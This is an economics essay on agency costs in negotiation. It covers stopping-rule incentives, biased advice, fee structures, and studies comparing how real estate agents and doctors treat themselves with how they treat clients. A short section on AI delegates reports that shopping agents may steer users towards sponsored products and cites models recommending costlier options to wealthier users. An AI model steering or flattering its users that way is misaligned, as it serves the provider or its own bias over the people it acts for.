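# Agency costs of human negotiators and what they imply for AI delegates

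## What is an agency cost in negotiation?

People often hire someone else to handle their most important negotiations. A family selling a house hires a real estate agent, an injured driver hires a lawyer to settle the claim, and a professional athlete hires a sports agent to bargain with the club. Economists call the person who hires the principal and the person who acts for them the agent. The agent usually knows the market better and has more time to negotiate. But the agent also has a financial interest of their own, and the deal that suits them may be worse for the principal than the one a loyal and equally informed representative would have won. That shortfall, together with whatever the two of them spend to limit it, is the agency cost. Economists have tried for decades to measure it, and legislatures, courts and players' unions have tried to reduce it. Their experience is relevant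 to the AI systems that companies now offer to shop and bargain for people, since these systems may also favour someone other than the user.

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, do not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) quoted that passage at the start of *Theory of the Firm*, the article that gave agency costs their standard definition. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service and give that person some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling wrote about shareholders and managers, but they named real estate and the performing arts as markets with the same problem.

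Jensen and Meckling divided agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are the time and money the principal spends watching and steering the agent. A home seller who pays for a second valuation, or who calls every week to ask about viewings, bears a monitoring cost. Jensen and Meckling also counted budgets, operating rules and pay schemes here, so a commission is itself a means of control. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to make sure the principal is compensated for bad conduct. A lawyer who buys insurance against his own mistakes bears a bonding cost. The residual loss is the dollar value of the gap that remains, despite monitoring and bonding, between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

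More supervision reduces the residual loss but costs money, so a sensible principal stops supervising once another hour of it costs more than it saves. Some loss therefore remains even in a well-run relationship. An agent who gets less than the ideal price may still be worth hiring, because the principal might have done worse alone.

Principals cannot simply order their agents to do better, because they cannot see everything their agents do or know. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In hidden action, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did to produce it, and chance also affects the result. When a house sells for a low price, the seller may not be able to tell whether the agent was lazy or the month was bad, as they could if the price depended on effort alone. In hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does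 not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent does and still be unable to judge whether it was right. For example, a seller sees the agent recommend an offer of $300,000, but only the agent may know that the buyer would have gone higher. Negotiation usually involves both problems.

### The stopping rule

The clearest case of divided interests comes at the end of a negotiation, when someone has to decide whether to try for more. Let *c* be the agent's cost of one more round, including the work for other clients that the agent puts off. Let *g* be the expected gain from that round, which is the average improvement in the deal, counting the chance of no improvement. The agent keeps a marginal share *s* of each extra dollar but bears all of *c*.

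One more round is worth *s* × *g* − *c* to the agent, who therefore continues only if *g* exceeds *c*/*s*. Agent and principal together gain *g* − *c*, so as a pair they should continue whenever *g* exceeds *c*. The principal bears none of the cost and receives (1 − *s*) × *g*, so the principal wants to continue whenever *g* is above zero.

With a share of 10% and a cost of $100 a round, the agent stops unless the next round promises more than $1,000. Three possible rounds show how the interests divide:

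| Expected gain from the round | Agent's net gain | Principal's gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$95 | $45 | −$50 |
| $600 | −$40 | $540 | $500 |
| $1,500 | $50 | $1,350 | $1,400 |

The agent and the principal both want a round that would gain $1,500. The principal also wants a round that would gain $600, but the agent refuses it, which wastes $500 of value. They disagree about a $50 round too, but refusing that one wastes nothing, because someone would have to spend $100 to win $50. An agent obliged to negotiate such rounds would eventually charge a higher fee. The waste comes from refusing rounds that would gain between $100 and $1,000.

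The size of that band depends on the agent's share. An agent with a 10% share gains from another round only if it adds more than ten times what the round costs the agent, and the multiple is higher for a smaller share. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, estimated that a home seller's agent in the United States typically kept 1.5% of each extra dollar. For an agent who spent $200 a week on a sale, another week would be worthwhile only if it raised the price by at least $13,333.

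One way to repair the rule, in principle, is to raise *s* to 100%. A lawyer who bought a claim outright for a fixed sum would keep every further dollar and would continue exactly when *g* exceeded *c*. Arrow's example of sharecropping shows the drawback. A tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent has the strongest possible reason to work hard, but also bears all the risk of weather and prices, which a poor tenant cannot afford. A client selling a claim would also have difficulty knowing what it was worth.

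Another repair leaves *s* unchanged and has the agent pay only the fraction *s* of the cost of each round. The agent then goes on when *s* × *g* > *s* × *c*, that is, whenever *g* exceeds *c*. Polinsky and Rubinfeld proposed a scheme of this kind for lawyers in 2003. According to *Contingent Fees*, a later paper on the same subject, the lawyer in their scheme recovers part of the costs of the case. The scheme needs a reliable figure for those costs, but much of what a lawyer spends on a case is time, which the client cannot easily check, so the problem of hidden action returns.

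The rule also counts only money from the present deal. Arrow stressed that professional ethics and reputation also reward and punish agents. If going one more round earns the agent client goodwill worth *r* dollars, the threshold falls to (*c* − *r*)/*s*. In the example above, a reputational gain of $50 a round would lower it from $1,000 to $500. The effect should be strongest where clients come back or talk to each other. Levitt and Syverson noted that home sales are often one-shot deals.

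### Why clients follow biased advice

In most negotiations the client makes the final decision. A seller can refuse an offer that the agent recommends, and a plaintiff can refuse a settlement. So the agent's threshold harms the client only if the client takes the agent's advice, and it may seem that a client who understood the stopping rule would ignore that advice.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explained why that is often a mistake. In their model, a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two want somewhat different things, and each knows it. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender will report only the broad range in which the truth lies, and the receiver will make the best decision they can with that report. Under some further assumptions, the report conveys more when the two sides' preferences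 are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The figures from the stopping rule illustrate this. Suppose a seller can accept an offer or refuse it in the hope of a better one, at the risk that the buyer will walk away. As far as the seller knows, the expected result of refusing is equally likely to be any figure from a $3,000 loss to a $3,000 gain. The agent knows the buyer and knows the right figure, but still finds another round worthwhile only if the seller's expected gain is more than $1,000. The agent therefore recommends accepting whenever the figure is below $1,000, even when it is between zero and $1,000 and the seller ought to refuse.

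The seller can work all this out and should still follow the agent's advice. When the agent advises accepting, refusing would bring between a loss of $3,000 and a gain of $1,000. The midpoint is a loss of $1,000, so accepting is better on average. When the agent advises refusing, refusing brings an average gain of $2,000. A seller who always follows the advice comes out $600 ahead on average, after the agent's 10%. A seller who ignores it and always accepts or always refuses gains nothing on average. A perfectly loyal adviser would have been worth $675. The $75 difference is a residual loss, which the seller knowingly bears.

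Whether the seller should follow the agent's advice depends on how much more the agent knows. If refusing the offer could lose the seller at most $500, advice to accept would imply that refusing leads to anything from a $500 loss to a $1,000 gain. The average of that range is a gain, so the seller should refuse the offer regardless of the agent's advice. Levitt and Syverson reached the same condition for home sales, where the owner follows distorted advice if the agent is sufficiently better informed.

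They also explained why such advice is crude. Once an offer meets the agent's own threshold, the agent wants the client to accept it, and so has a reason to call it extraordinary even when it is barely good enough. Clients learn to discount the adjectives, so only the recommendation to accept or refuse is informative. An agent could make stronger praise believable by offering to pay the client something if the client accepts, since the agent would gain from doing so only if the offer were very good.

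### Four ways of paying an agent

The stopping rule assumed the agent earns a share of the result. Agents also work for flat fees, hourly fees and payments from other parties, and each arrangement gives them a different reason to depart from the client's interest.

Paying the agent a share of the proceeds ties the agent's income to the client's. Commissions work this way, as do contingency fees, under which a lawyer receives only a share of the money recovered. The client has to observe only the final sum, which is usually easy. The agent always prefers a better deal to a worse one but will not work hard enough to get it, and tends to settle early.

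Under a flat fee the marginal share is zero. One more round costs the agent *c* and brings in nothing, so however large the expected gain, the agent does best to close the file. There is some evidence of this from criminal defence in the United States. In 2017 six counties in North Carolina had to switch from paying court-appointed lawyers by the hour to paying them a flat fee for each case they closed, while other counties kept the hourly rate. Lee (2021), in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, compared case outcomes in the two groups before and after the change. In a later version of the study, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, he reported that defendants under the flat fee became 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to go to jail or prison. More of them pleaded guilty, and he traced the change mainly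 to lawyers putting in less effort. The choice of counties was arbitrary, so differences in lawyers' ability are an unlikely explanation. Some places set separate fees for separate events, and *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* gives the example of $200 for a plea and $500 for a trial. At those rates, a trial that takes more than two and a half times as long as a plea pays less per hour.

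An hourly fee reverses the distortion. If another round of negotiation costs the agent $100 in work and the client pays $150 for it, the agent gains $50 by continuing, even if the round is expected to bring the client only $50 before the fee. Clients who knew how much work a case deserved could order that many hours, but they hire lawyers partly for that knowledge. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, compared American states and studied malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law that limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees lengthened the time to settlement and encouraged weaker lawsuits.

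Counterparty pay is money the agent receives from the other side of the deal or from a third party, such as a commission from the company whose product the client buys. While the first three arrangements mostly distort how long and hard the agent works, counterparty pay distorts which deal the agent recommends, because the agent earns more from one option than from another regardless of which is better for the client. Steering means guiding a client towards the option that pays the agent more. Levitt and Syverson give the example of a travel agent who mentions only the airlines that pay the highest commission.

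*How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) gives a reason why counterparty pay might persist among honest people. In its model, a broker has to make an effort to find out which financial product suits a customer. A commission that depends on selling a specialised product gives the broker a reason to make that effort, and the arrangement can work well when customers are wary of the broker's motives. The result depends heavily on that wariness. The paper's 2010 draft showed that when customers overlook the conflict of interest, product companies raise both prices and commissions and charge nothing for the advice itself. The advice looks free to these customers, although they pay the most for it through the higher prices.

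Economists can design fee schedules that perform better in theory than any of these four. Arrow argued that people rarely use them because complicated contracts take time and money to write, understand and enforce. A client may reasonably accept the distortion of a plain percentage fee to avoid having to learn how a complicated one works and check which of its clauses applies.

### AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or transacts for a person and has the authority to commit them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a delegate, which acts without the user's approval at each step, from an adviser, whose proposals the user can change or reject, and notes that all the major AI companies now offer delegates. Behind each delegate is a provider, the company that builds or runs it and earns money from it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi,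 Rusak and colleagues expect that money to come from subscriptions, usage charges or advertising. They also distinguish delegates that users bring to a marketplace from delegates that the marketplace supplies, which may steer users towards whatever suits the marketplace. Because software does not work for a commission, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats monitoring and bonding as the only remedies left. But the provider does respond to money, and its choices are hard to inspect. For example, a user cannot see whether a shopping delegate has a reason to promote sponsored products (MIT IDE, *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*). A delegate may also depart from the user's wishes without any payment. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of thirteen AI models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than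 to poorer users who made the same request.

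## Do real estate agents get more for their own homes than for their clients'?

A home seller in the United States typically pays a commission of 6% of the sale price. Half goes to the buyer's agent. The listing agent, who negotiates for the seller, gives roughly half of the remaining 3% to their firm and so keeps about 1.5 cents of each additional dollar in the price. In Levitt and Syverson's example, an agent with this share and costs of $200 a week gains from another week on the market only if it adds at least $13,333 to the price. For the owner of a $300,000 house, that increase would be a return of more than 4% in a single week.

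When agents sell their own homes, they collect the whole gain from a higher price and have no reason to settle early. This makes it easier to compare how they act for themselves and for clients than it is in many other trades, such as surgery. If agents talk their clients into selling too soon, an agent's house should sell for more than a client's identical house and take longer to sell. Researchers have found the higher price much more regularly than the longer wait, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

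### The Chicago suburbs

Levitt and Syverson studied 98,038 sales of detached houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, using data from the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database in which agents advertise houses to one another. In 3,330 of those sales the listing agent owned the house. They left out any house that sold twice within three years, because people who buy houses to renovate and resell often hold real estate licences.

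On the same block, agents' houses sold for $48,445 more than other houses on average and took about 15 days longer to sell. Most of that price gap has nothing to do with divided loyalty, since agents tend to own larger and newer houses. Levitt and Syverson therefore estimated how much each recorded feature of a house adds to its price and to its time on the market, and looked at what gap remained between agents' houses and clients' houses. They added the features in four steps:

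| Features taken into account | Price gap | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| City, year and size of the house | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| Also age, style, materials and fittings | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| Also 61 words and phrases from the listing description | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| Also the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |

A gap of 3.7% is about $7,700 at the median price of $208,000. If an agent had waited nine and a half more days to get a client that much more, the client would have kept about $7,240 after the commission and the agent would have received about $115. At $200 a week, the delay would have cost $271. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary by the NBER, which issued the study, gives similar figures of $10,434 for the homeowner and $167 for the agent.

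Greater patience probably doesn't explain why agents get more for their own homes. Levitt and Syverson calculated that a client would need to discount the future at 140% a year to be indifferent between selling at once and waiting 9.5 days for 3.7% more. Even at a high rate of 20% a year, the agents' advantage is worth 3.2% of the price.

The gap could also arise because the agents who own homes in these suburbs are better at selling than other agents. To check this, Levitt and Syverson compared the price of each agent's own house with the prices the same agent obtained for clients. The price gap fell to 2.9%, and the extra time on the market fell to 6.5 days. So about a fifth of the original price gap seems to reflect differences between agents, and the rest persists when comparing sales by the same agent. The 2.9% figure is the fairer one here, because a client wants to know how the agent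 they hired would behave if the house were the agent's own.

Levitt and Syverson also tested whether the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, since clients who know little have more reason to follow biased advice. On blocks where the houses differed most in style, so that owners could learn little about their own home's value from a neighbour's sale, agents got 4.3% more for their own homes. On the most uniform blocks they got 2.3% more, and the difference in time to sell was not statistically significant. The gap also shrank over time, from 4.9% and more than two extra weeks on the market in 1992–1995 to 2.9% and two and a half extra days in 2000–2002, when sellers could look up recent prices online.

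Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from sales in which the buyer had no agent or was represented by the listing agent. Buyers without independent advice should be easier to bargain with. Agents selling their own homes got 1.9% more from these buyers than from others, but agents selling clients' homes got the same price from both. The commission may explain the difference. With no second agent to pay, the listing agent's commission doubles, so an agent acting for a client has a strong reason not to risk the deal by bargaining hard. An agent who owns the house also saves a commission, but the saving is small compared with the price of the house.

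### Texas houses and condominiums

Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005), in *Conflicts between principals and agents*, found a similar price gap at about the same time. In Texas sales from 1998 to 2002, agents sold their own houses for about 4.5% more than their clients' houses, so the gap was not peculiar to Chicago. But the agents' houses sold no faster or slower than their clients', although Levitt and Syverson had predicted both a higher price and a longer wait.

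Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2007), in *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums*, then studied 21,051 condominium listings in the same part of Texas, about 9,500 of which did not sell. Condominiums resemble each other more than detached houses do, so an agent's property is less likely to be better in some way that the data miss. After correcting for the unsold listings, the researchers found a price gap similar to the one for houses. Agents' condominiums also stayed on the market longer than clients' did, which had not been true of houses.

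These results fit the Chicago findings only in part. If agents profit from knowing more than their clients, the gap should be smaller where properties are alike and prices are easy to compare, as it was on the uniform Chicago blocks. In the Texas condominiums it was not noticeably smaller. Condominiums with the same floor plan can also differ a lot inside, for example if one has a new kitchen, so even in this sample agents may still have been selling better property.

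### What the listing descriptions add

Levitt and Syverson knew that agents' homes might be more attractive in ways their data did not capture, and their summary figures give some reason to worry. The word "granite" appeared in 2% of all listings, but among houses on the same block, agents used it 3.3 percentage points more often for their own homes than for clients' homes. "Renovated" or "remodeled" appeared in about 8% of all listings and was also more common in agents' own listings, by 3.4 points. Levitt and Syverson controlled for those words, but they chose their list of 61 in advance.

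Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, argued that the list was far too short. They compared two houses in Phoenix, Arizona, that sold 13 days apart in October 2002, one for $124,000 and the other for $88,000. Both were in the same small census district and had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and just under 1,500 square feet of living space. The first listing described a custom kitchen, an in-ground pool and a spa, while the second described a house that needed cosmetic repairs and a pool that needed replastering. Every buyer who visited would have seen the difference, but a researcher using only the database's standard fields would have seen two nearly identical houses. If the seller of the first had been an agent, the researcher would have attributed the extra $36,000 to the seller being an agent. This error is called omitted-variable bias,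 which means attributing to the factor under study a difference caused by something missing from the data.

Liu and colleagues used the full text of the descriptions to correct it. They collected listings for some 380,000 sales, from Atlanta for 2007–2016 and Phoenix for 2000–2013, and started with the 2,000 most frequent words in each city. To decide which words to take into account, they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the weight given to each word. A word keeps some weight only if it improves the prediction by enough to outweigh the penalty, and all other words get a weight of exactly zero.

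Running LASSO once keeps the words that predict price, which in these data include "dock" and "fixer", words that go with large price differences. It discards words that individually matter little to price, and many of these are common in agents' own listings, such as new paint, new carpet and new lighting. Suppose each of those three adds 0.5% to the price of a house and is 40 percentage points more common among agents' homes. Leaving out all three would create a false gap of 0.6%, and there are many more than three such words.

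For this reason Liu and colleagues ran the procedure a second time, to find the words that predict whether the seller is an agent. They then included every word from either list in an ordinary comparison of prices. Econometricians call this double selection. In Atlanta the first run kept 383 words and the second kept 224, with only 21 on both lists, so the first run alone would have missed about 200 words that distinguish agents' homes from other homes. The combined lists had 586 words in Atlanta and 613 in Phoenix.

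The results for agents' own homes, compared with clients' homes of similar size and age in the same postal area, were as follows:

| Listing text taken into account | Atlanta | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Levitt and Syverson's list | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Words chosen by double selection | 1.5% (not statistically significant) | 1.7% |

Liu and colleagues found roughly the same gap as earlier researchers when they left out the text, but more than half of it disappeared in both cities when they included it. The version published in 2020 argues that the earlier researchers had mistaken omitted-variable bias for agents exploiting their knowledge.

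To check whether any 600 extra variables would shrink the gap, Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions at random among the houses and repeated the analysis. The gap went back to 3.0% in Atlanta and 3.6% in Phoenix, almost exactly what it had been in the same sample without any text. They also chose the words using half of the sales and measured the gap on the other half, with nearly the same results. Finally, they compared sales of the same house, using only houses that had sold at least twice. This controls for everything permanent about a house, such as its location, but not for a renovation between the two sales. In this comparison, the gap in Phoenix was 2.9% without the text and 1.3% with it.

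The Phoenix figures also cast doubt on one of Levitt and Syverson's checks. To estimate how far unseen features might bias their result, they assumed that these features were related to agent ownership in the same way as the features they could measure. On that assumption, the true gap in Chicago was 3.4%, slightly below the 3.7% they reported. But in a Phoenix comparison within small census districts, adding the text raised the explained share of price variation only from 92.9% to 94.6%, while the gap fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. Details that explain little of the variation in prices overall can still account for much of the price gap between agents' and clients' homes.

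### How much weight the challenge can bear

Liu and colleagues concluded that agents do not use their advantage in information to their clients' detriment, but their figures do not support so strong a conclusion. In Phoenix, a statistically significant gap of 1.7% remained. The Atlanta estimate was almost the same, at 1.5%, but was not significant. The two results differ mostly in precision, because the Phoenix sample was much larger and 6% of its sales involved an agent's own home, against about 2% in Atlanta. The margin of error in Atlanta runs from about -0.5% to about 3.5%, which includes both no gap and the 3.3% gap that Liu and colleagues started with.

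Liu and colleagues ran simulations to check that their method could detect a small effect, and reported that it could reliably detect one of 1.5% in Atlanta. But the simulations gave each sale an independent random error. Real errors come in clusters, because the same agent or neighbourhood may do unusually well in many sales. The margins of error they reported for the real data allow for this clustering, but the simulations don't, so the simulations probably overstate how well the Atlanta data can reveal a small effect.

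Their case against the rest of the Chicago evidence is stronger. Like Levitt and Syverson, they found larger gaps in neighbourhoods with more varied houses, measured by differences in living area. Before they used the text, the gap in Phoenix was 4.0% in the most varied neighbourhoods and 2.8% in the least varied. Afterwards, the gaps were 1.6% and 1.3%. In Atlanta, the difference between the most and least varied neighbourhoods shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 0.8. The pattern that looked like agents exploiting uninformed clients may have arisen largely because standard data describe unusual houses poorly.

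The gap's earlier decline did not recur in Phoenix either. If the internet had narrowed the gap by informing sellers, the gap should have kept shrinking after 2002. Instead it grew from 2.5% in 2000–2003 to 4.9% in 2010–2013 when the text is left out of the estimate, and from 0.9% to 2.6% when it is included. Liu and colleagues point out that property websites gave sellers more information but did not change agents' incentive to get a high price for their own homes. Some of the growth may also come from changes in which agents were selling and what they had done to their houses.

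Agents write the listing descriptions, so an analysis that takes the wording into account would hide part of their failure to serve clients if they described their own homes more carefully. There is little evidence that they do. In Phoenix, descriptions averaged 437 characters for agents' own homes and 426 for clients' homes, and most of the words that mattered named things a buyer can check, such as granite counters or a new ceiling.

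The objection is stronger when applied to the improvements themselves. The words most typical of agents' own listings describe cheap work done shortly before a sale. Agents seem to know that fresh paint and new carpet are worthwhile. If they do not tell their clients this, or do not press the point, the clients lose money through their agents' neglect, but the text analysis counts that loss as a difference between houses. However, agents paid for the work on their own homes, and some clients surely ignored the advice. Sale prices alone cannot separate these cases.

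### Do better-kept homes sell faster?

Levitt and Syverson argued that only deliberate waiting could explain why agents' own homes in Chicago sold for more but took longer to sell. If the homes were nicer, or if the agents worked harder to sell them, the homes should have sold for more but also faster.

The argument depends on agents' homes taking longer to sell, which other researchers have had trouble finding. In Atlanta, Liu and colleagues found that agents' homes spent 1.9 more days on the market than clients' homes before controlling for text, and 0.7 more days after. In Phoenix the figures were 2.1 and 1.7, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Rutherford and colleagues had found no difference for houses in Texas, and in Chicago the extra wait had fallen to two and a half days by 2000–2002. The longer wait appeared clearly only in Chicago in the 1990s, in the Texas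 condominiums, and in Phoenix during the housing bust of the late 2000s, when agents' homes took almost ten days longer to sell and sold for 1.9% more even after controlling for text.

The Phoenix bust looks very much like what Levitt and Syverson described. Buyers were scarce, sellers who held out might wait a long time for the next offer, and agents seem to have been more willing to hold out for themselves than for clients. But the bust was the only one of the four periods Liu and colleagues examined in Phoenix with a reliable difference in time on the market. When they limited the sample to agents who had sold at least one home of their own, in neighbourhoods where agents had sold their own homes, the price gap in the bust was 1.6% and no longer statistically significant.

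Even for Chicago the reply is weaker than it seems, because its premise that better houses sell faster does not fit Levitt and Syverson's own estimates. Houses with four or more bathrooms took about 49 days longer to sell than otherwise similar houses with one, and houses less than six years old took about 42 days longer than those between six and ten years old. Luxurious houses may have fewer potential buyers, or their owners may hope for a higher price. In the first table above, the agents' extra time on the market fell from 16.9 days to 9.5 when Levitt and Syverson took more features into account. If desirable features made houses sell faster, this adjustment would have widened the gap. Fresh paint may affect selling time differently from an extra bathroom, so some of the longer wait in Chicago may still reflect agents' patience, but the wait cannot prove that the houses were equally good.

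Agents may work harder to sell their own homes even if those homes take about as long to sell as their clients' homes. In the condominium study's model, agents put more effort into finding buyers for their own property, which shortens the wait, but they also ask a higher price, which makes each buyer less likely to accept and lengthens the wait. The two effects may cancel out. A higher price with no extra delay, as in the Texas houses and most of the Phoenix data, therefore fits agents who work harder for themselves at least as well as agents who mislead clients into selling early. The client loses either way, but better information about prices would help against bad advice and do little to make an agent return calls or arrange more viewings.

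### Sellers who know the market

Bono, Benefield and Allen (2021), in *Do As I Say and As I Do*, tried to separate these explanations by studying sales of residential rental property. Its owners have usually bought and sold before, so they are better able than most homeowners to recognise good advice and act on it. Bono and colleagues found no difference between agents' and clients' properties in either price or time on the market.

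They took the lack of a difference among investors to mean that the gaps in earlier studies came from agents' superior knowledge rather than from shirking, since an agent who shirks would presumably do so for an investor too. That is a reasonable reading, but experienced owners may also be better at noticing when an agent does little, which would reduce shirking. The omitted-variable account predicts much the same result. If agents' own family homes sell for more because agents fit them out with granite counters and new carpet, there is less reason to expect such improvements in property they let to tenants. The finding therefore does not settle why a difference appears among family homes.

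### The size of the remaining gap

The most precise estimate is for Phoenix, where agents got 1.7% more for their own homes (margin of error about 1.1% to 2.3%) after Liu and colleagues controlled for the text of the listings. In the narrowest sample, limited to agents who sold their own homes and to neighbourhoods where agents did so, the gap was 1.0%. The estimates for Atlanta are similar but much less certain. On a $200,000 house, a gap of 1% to 2% is $2,000 to $4,000, and the upper end is more than the $3,000 the listing agent takes home from the sale.

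This figure can't simply be applied to Chicago in the 1990s, when sellers had far less information. But if accounting for the fuller text had removed the same proportion of the gap there as in Phoenix, the 3.7% estimate would fall to about 1.5%, and the 2.9% estimate from comparing agents with themselves would fall to about 1.2%. The true gap could be lower still, because a short listing description leaves out much that a buyer sees on a visit. It could also be higher if agents' homes were better prepared for sale because agents hadn't shared good advice with their clients.

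## What does it show when experts treat themselves differently from their clients?

As in the house-price studies, economists have compared what doctors, rental agents and financial advisers choose for themselves with what their clients get. These own-account comparisons use the expert's own deal as a stand-in for what a perfectly loyal agent would have done, which nobody can observe directly. Clients can fare worse for at least five reasons, only some of which involve disloyalty, so a gap doesn't by itself show that the expert was disloyal.

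| Possible cause | Example from home sales | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The agent keeps 1.5% of an extra dollar won for a client, but all of it on their own house | See whether the gap changes when agents earn their money differently |
| Knowledge | The agent knows what the house is worth and the client does not | Compare experts whose knowledge is more and less relevant |
| Taste | Agents may be more patient than other sellers | Compare experts with people in similar circumstances |
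| Quality | The agent's house has a better kitchen | Compare sales of the same property |
| Who becomes an expert | Good bargainers may be more likely to become agents | Compare the agent's own deals with those the same agent handled for clients |

Knowledge is the hardest of these to classify. People hire agents partly for their knowledge, so an agent who uses a valuable fact for themselves but keeps it from a client imposes an agency cost. If the agent is instead compared with people who hired nobody, the gap in their results only measures what the fact is worth.

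For the gap to measure disloyalty, experts and clients must therefore have similar property or needs and want similar things, and the clients must have relied on an equally able expert and followed the advice. The expert's own choice must also be a good one, which is easy to overlook. Let *B* be the best result a loyal and competent agent could get, *E* what the expert gets for themselves, and *P* what the principal gets. The principal's whole shortfall is

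*B* − *P* = (*B* − *E*) + (*E* − *P*).

Comparing how experts treat themselves with how they treat their clients measures only *E* − *P*. If experts make the same mistake for themselves as for their clients, the resulting loss is part of *B* − *E*, so the comparison leaves it out, however large it is.

### Home buyers in Singapore

In Singapore, real estate agents buy homes for less than other people do. *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?* (Agarwal, He and colleagues, 2019) studied 108,534 purchases of private apartments and condominiums between 1995 and 2012 and matched the buyers' names with the public register of agents. The 5,775 purchases by agents cost 2.54% less than comparable purchases by others. Comparing prices for the same home, which was possible when a home sold more than once and an agent was one of the buyers, gave a discount of 1.52%, so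 part of the larger figure probably reflects differences between the homes.

Buyers in Singapore need not hire an agent, and the comparison group was everyone else who bought a home, with or without one. So the discount is weak evidence of how agents treat clients and much better evidence of what their knowledge is worth. For some resales in 2010–2012, Agarwal and colleagues also had the asking price. Agents picked homes with asking prices about 0.5% lower, which accounts for roughly 20% of the discount, and then bargained the price down by 1.8% more than other buyers did, which accounts for roughly 70%. The discount was 3.1% in buildings where prices varied widely and 1.6% where they varied little. Agents got no discount from investors, but they did get one from the sellers least able to resist, who were people selling the home they lived in and people in financial distress.

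Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the American test on sellers and found that Singapore agents did not get higher prices for their own homes than for other people's. Sellers' agents there earned a commission of only 1% to 2%, so they had as little reason as American agents to hold out for a better price for a client. If earning only a small share of any extra money were enough to produce a price gap, Singapore should have had one too. But Agarwal and colleagues mention the result only in passing, so it is weak evidence.

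In October 2010 the government set up a regulator for real estate agents, which banned dual agency, where one agent represents both sides of a deal. The discount on agents' own purchases then fell from 2.66% to 0.93%, and Agarwal and colleagues credit the regulator with curbing unethical practices. The evidence for that is thin, because they had only about two years of sales from after the change, the fall was not statistically significant, and the discount seemed to grow among newly built homes.

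### Landlords with an agent in the family

An agent's relatives can expect loyalty without being experts themselves, so comparing them with other clients helps separate loyalty from knowledge and taste. Nevada requires agents to disclose when the owner of a property they advertise holds a real estate licence or has a close tie to someone who does. *Is there a Principal-Agency Problem with Real Estate Agents in Rental Markets?* (Lopez, 2022) used these disclosures to compare 270,071 leases signed in Las Vegas between 2009 and 2019.

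On average, agents' own properties rented for 3.7% more than those of unconnected landlords, and properties whose owners had ties to an agent rented for 8.1% more. Lopez then compared leases arranged by the same agent and controlled for the property, the neighbourhood and the terms of the lease. The premiums fell to 0.7% for agents and 1.1% for landlords tied to them, or about $9 and $14 a month on the average rent of $1,290. The two premiums were not statistically different. If agents got higher rents only because they were unusually shrewd or patient, the landlords tied to them should not have done just as well, so loyalty is the more natural explanation.

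There are two reasons for caution. Some of these properties may have been the agent's own, since the disclosed ties include an agent's firm or family trust as well as relatives. Also, the controls removed more than four-fifths of both raw gaps, and slightly better upkeep that the data did not record could account for the rest. Unrecorded improvements similarly seem to explain much of the gap in Phoenix house prices.

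Even if the whole premium on agents' own properties reflects loyalty, it is surprisingly small. Landlords in Las Vegas commonly pay a flat commission of about $600, which the landlord's agent shares with the tenant's, so the agent earns nothing extra from a higher rent. The agent's only reward for seeking a better offer is goodwill. Lopez suggests this may often be enough, because finding a tenant takes little work, landlords come back with repeat business, and they can judge the agent's result against many similar rentals. The premium was in fact smaller where market rents were easy to predict and where the listing agent was experienced.

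### Doctors as patients

Doctors who fall ill or give birth usually have another doctor treat them. Comparing their care with other people's shows what an agent does for a client who can check the advice. Childbirth in the United States is a good test because obstetricians paid per procedure earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal delivery. The difference is about $370 at the rates of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, although a caesarean usually takes less time.

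Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found 3,286 doctors among the mothers in 582,528 first births in California between 1996 and 2005. They compared these doctors with mothers from other families with at least one college-educated parent, controlling for health risks. In most hospitals, the doctors were 2.1 percentage points (7%) less likely to have a caesarean. The whole difference came from caesareans decided on after labour had begun, when a patient has no time for a second opinion. Texas records showed a similar gap and also listed the mothers' specialties. The caesarean rate was about 4 points lower than other mothers' for doctors in fields relevant to childbirth, but only about 1 point lower for doctors in other fields. General wealth or status would not explain this difference between specialties.

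To isolate the effect of pay, Johnson and Rehavi looked at hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid almost all its doctors a salary and bore the extra cost of an operation. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate 4.9 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital. In the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were doctors were about 3.5 points more likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. A dislike of surgery or better health might explain why doctors have fewer caesareans in ordinary hospitals, but it cannot easily explain why they have more when the financial incentive reverses. Only 520 of the mothers who were doctors gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so the estimate is imprecise, and the change in the gap between the two settings could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

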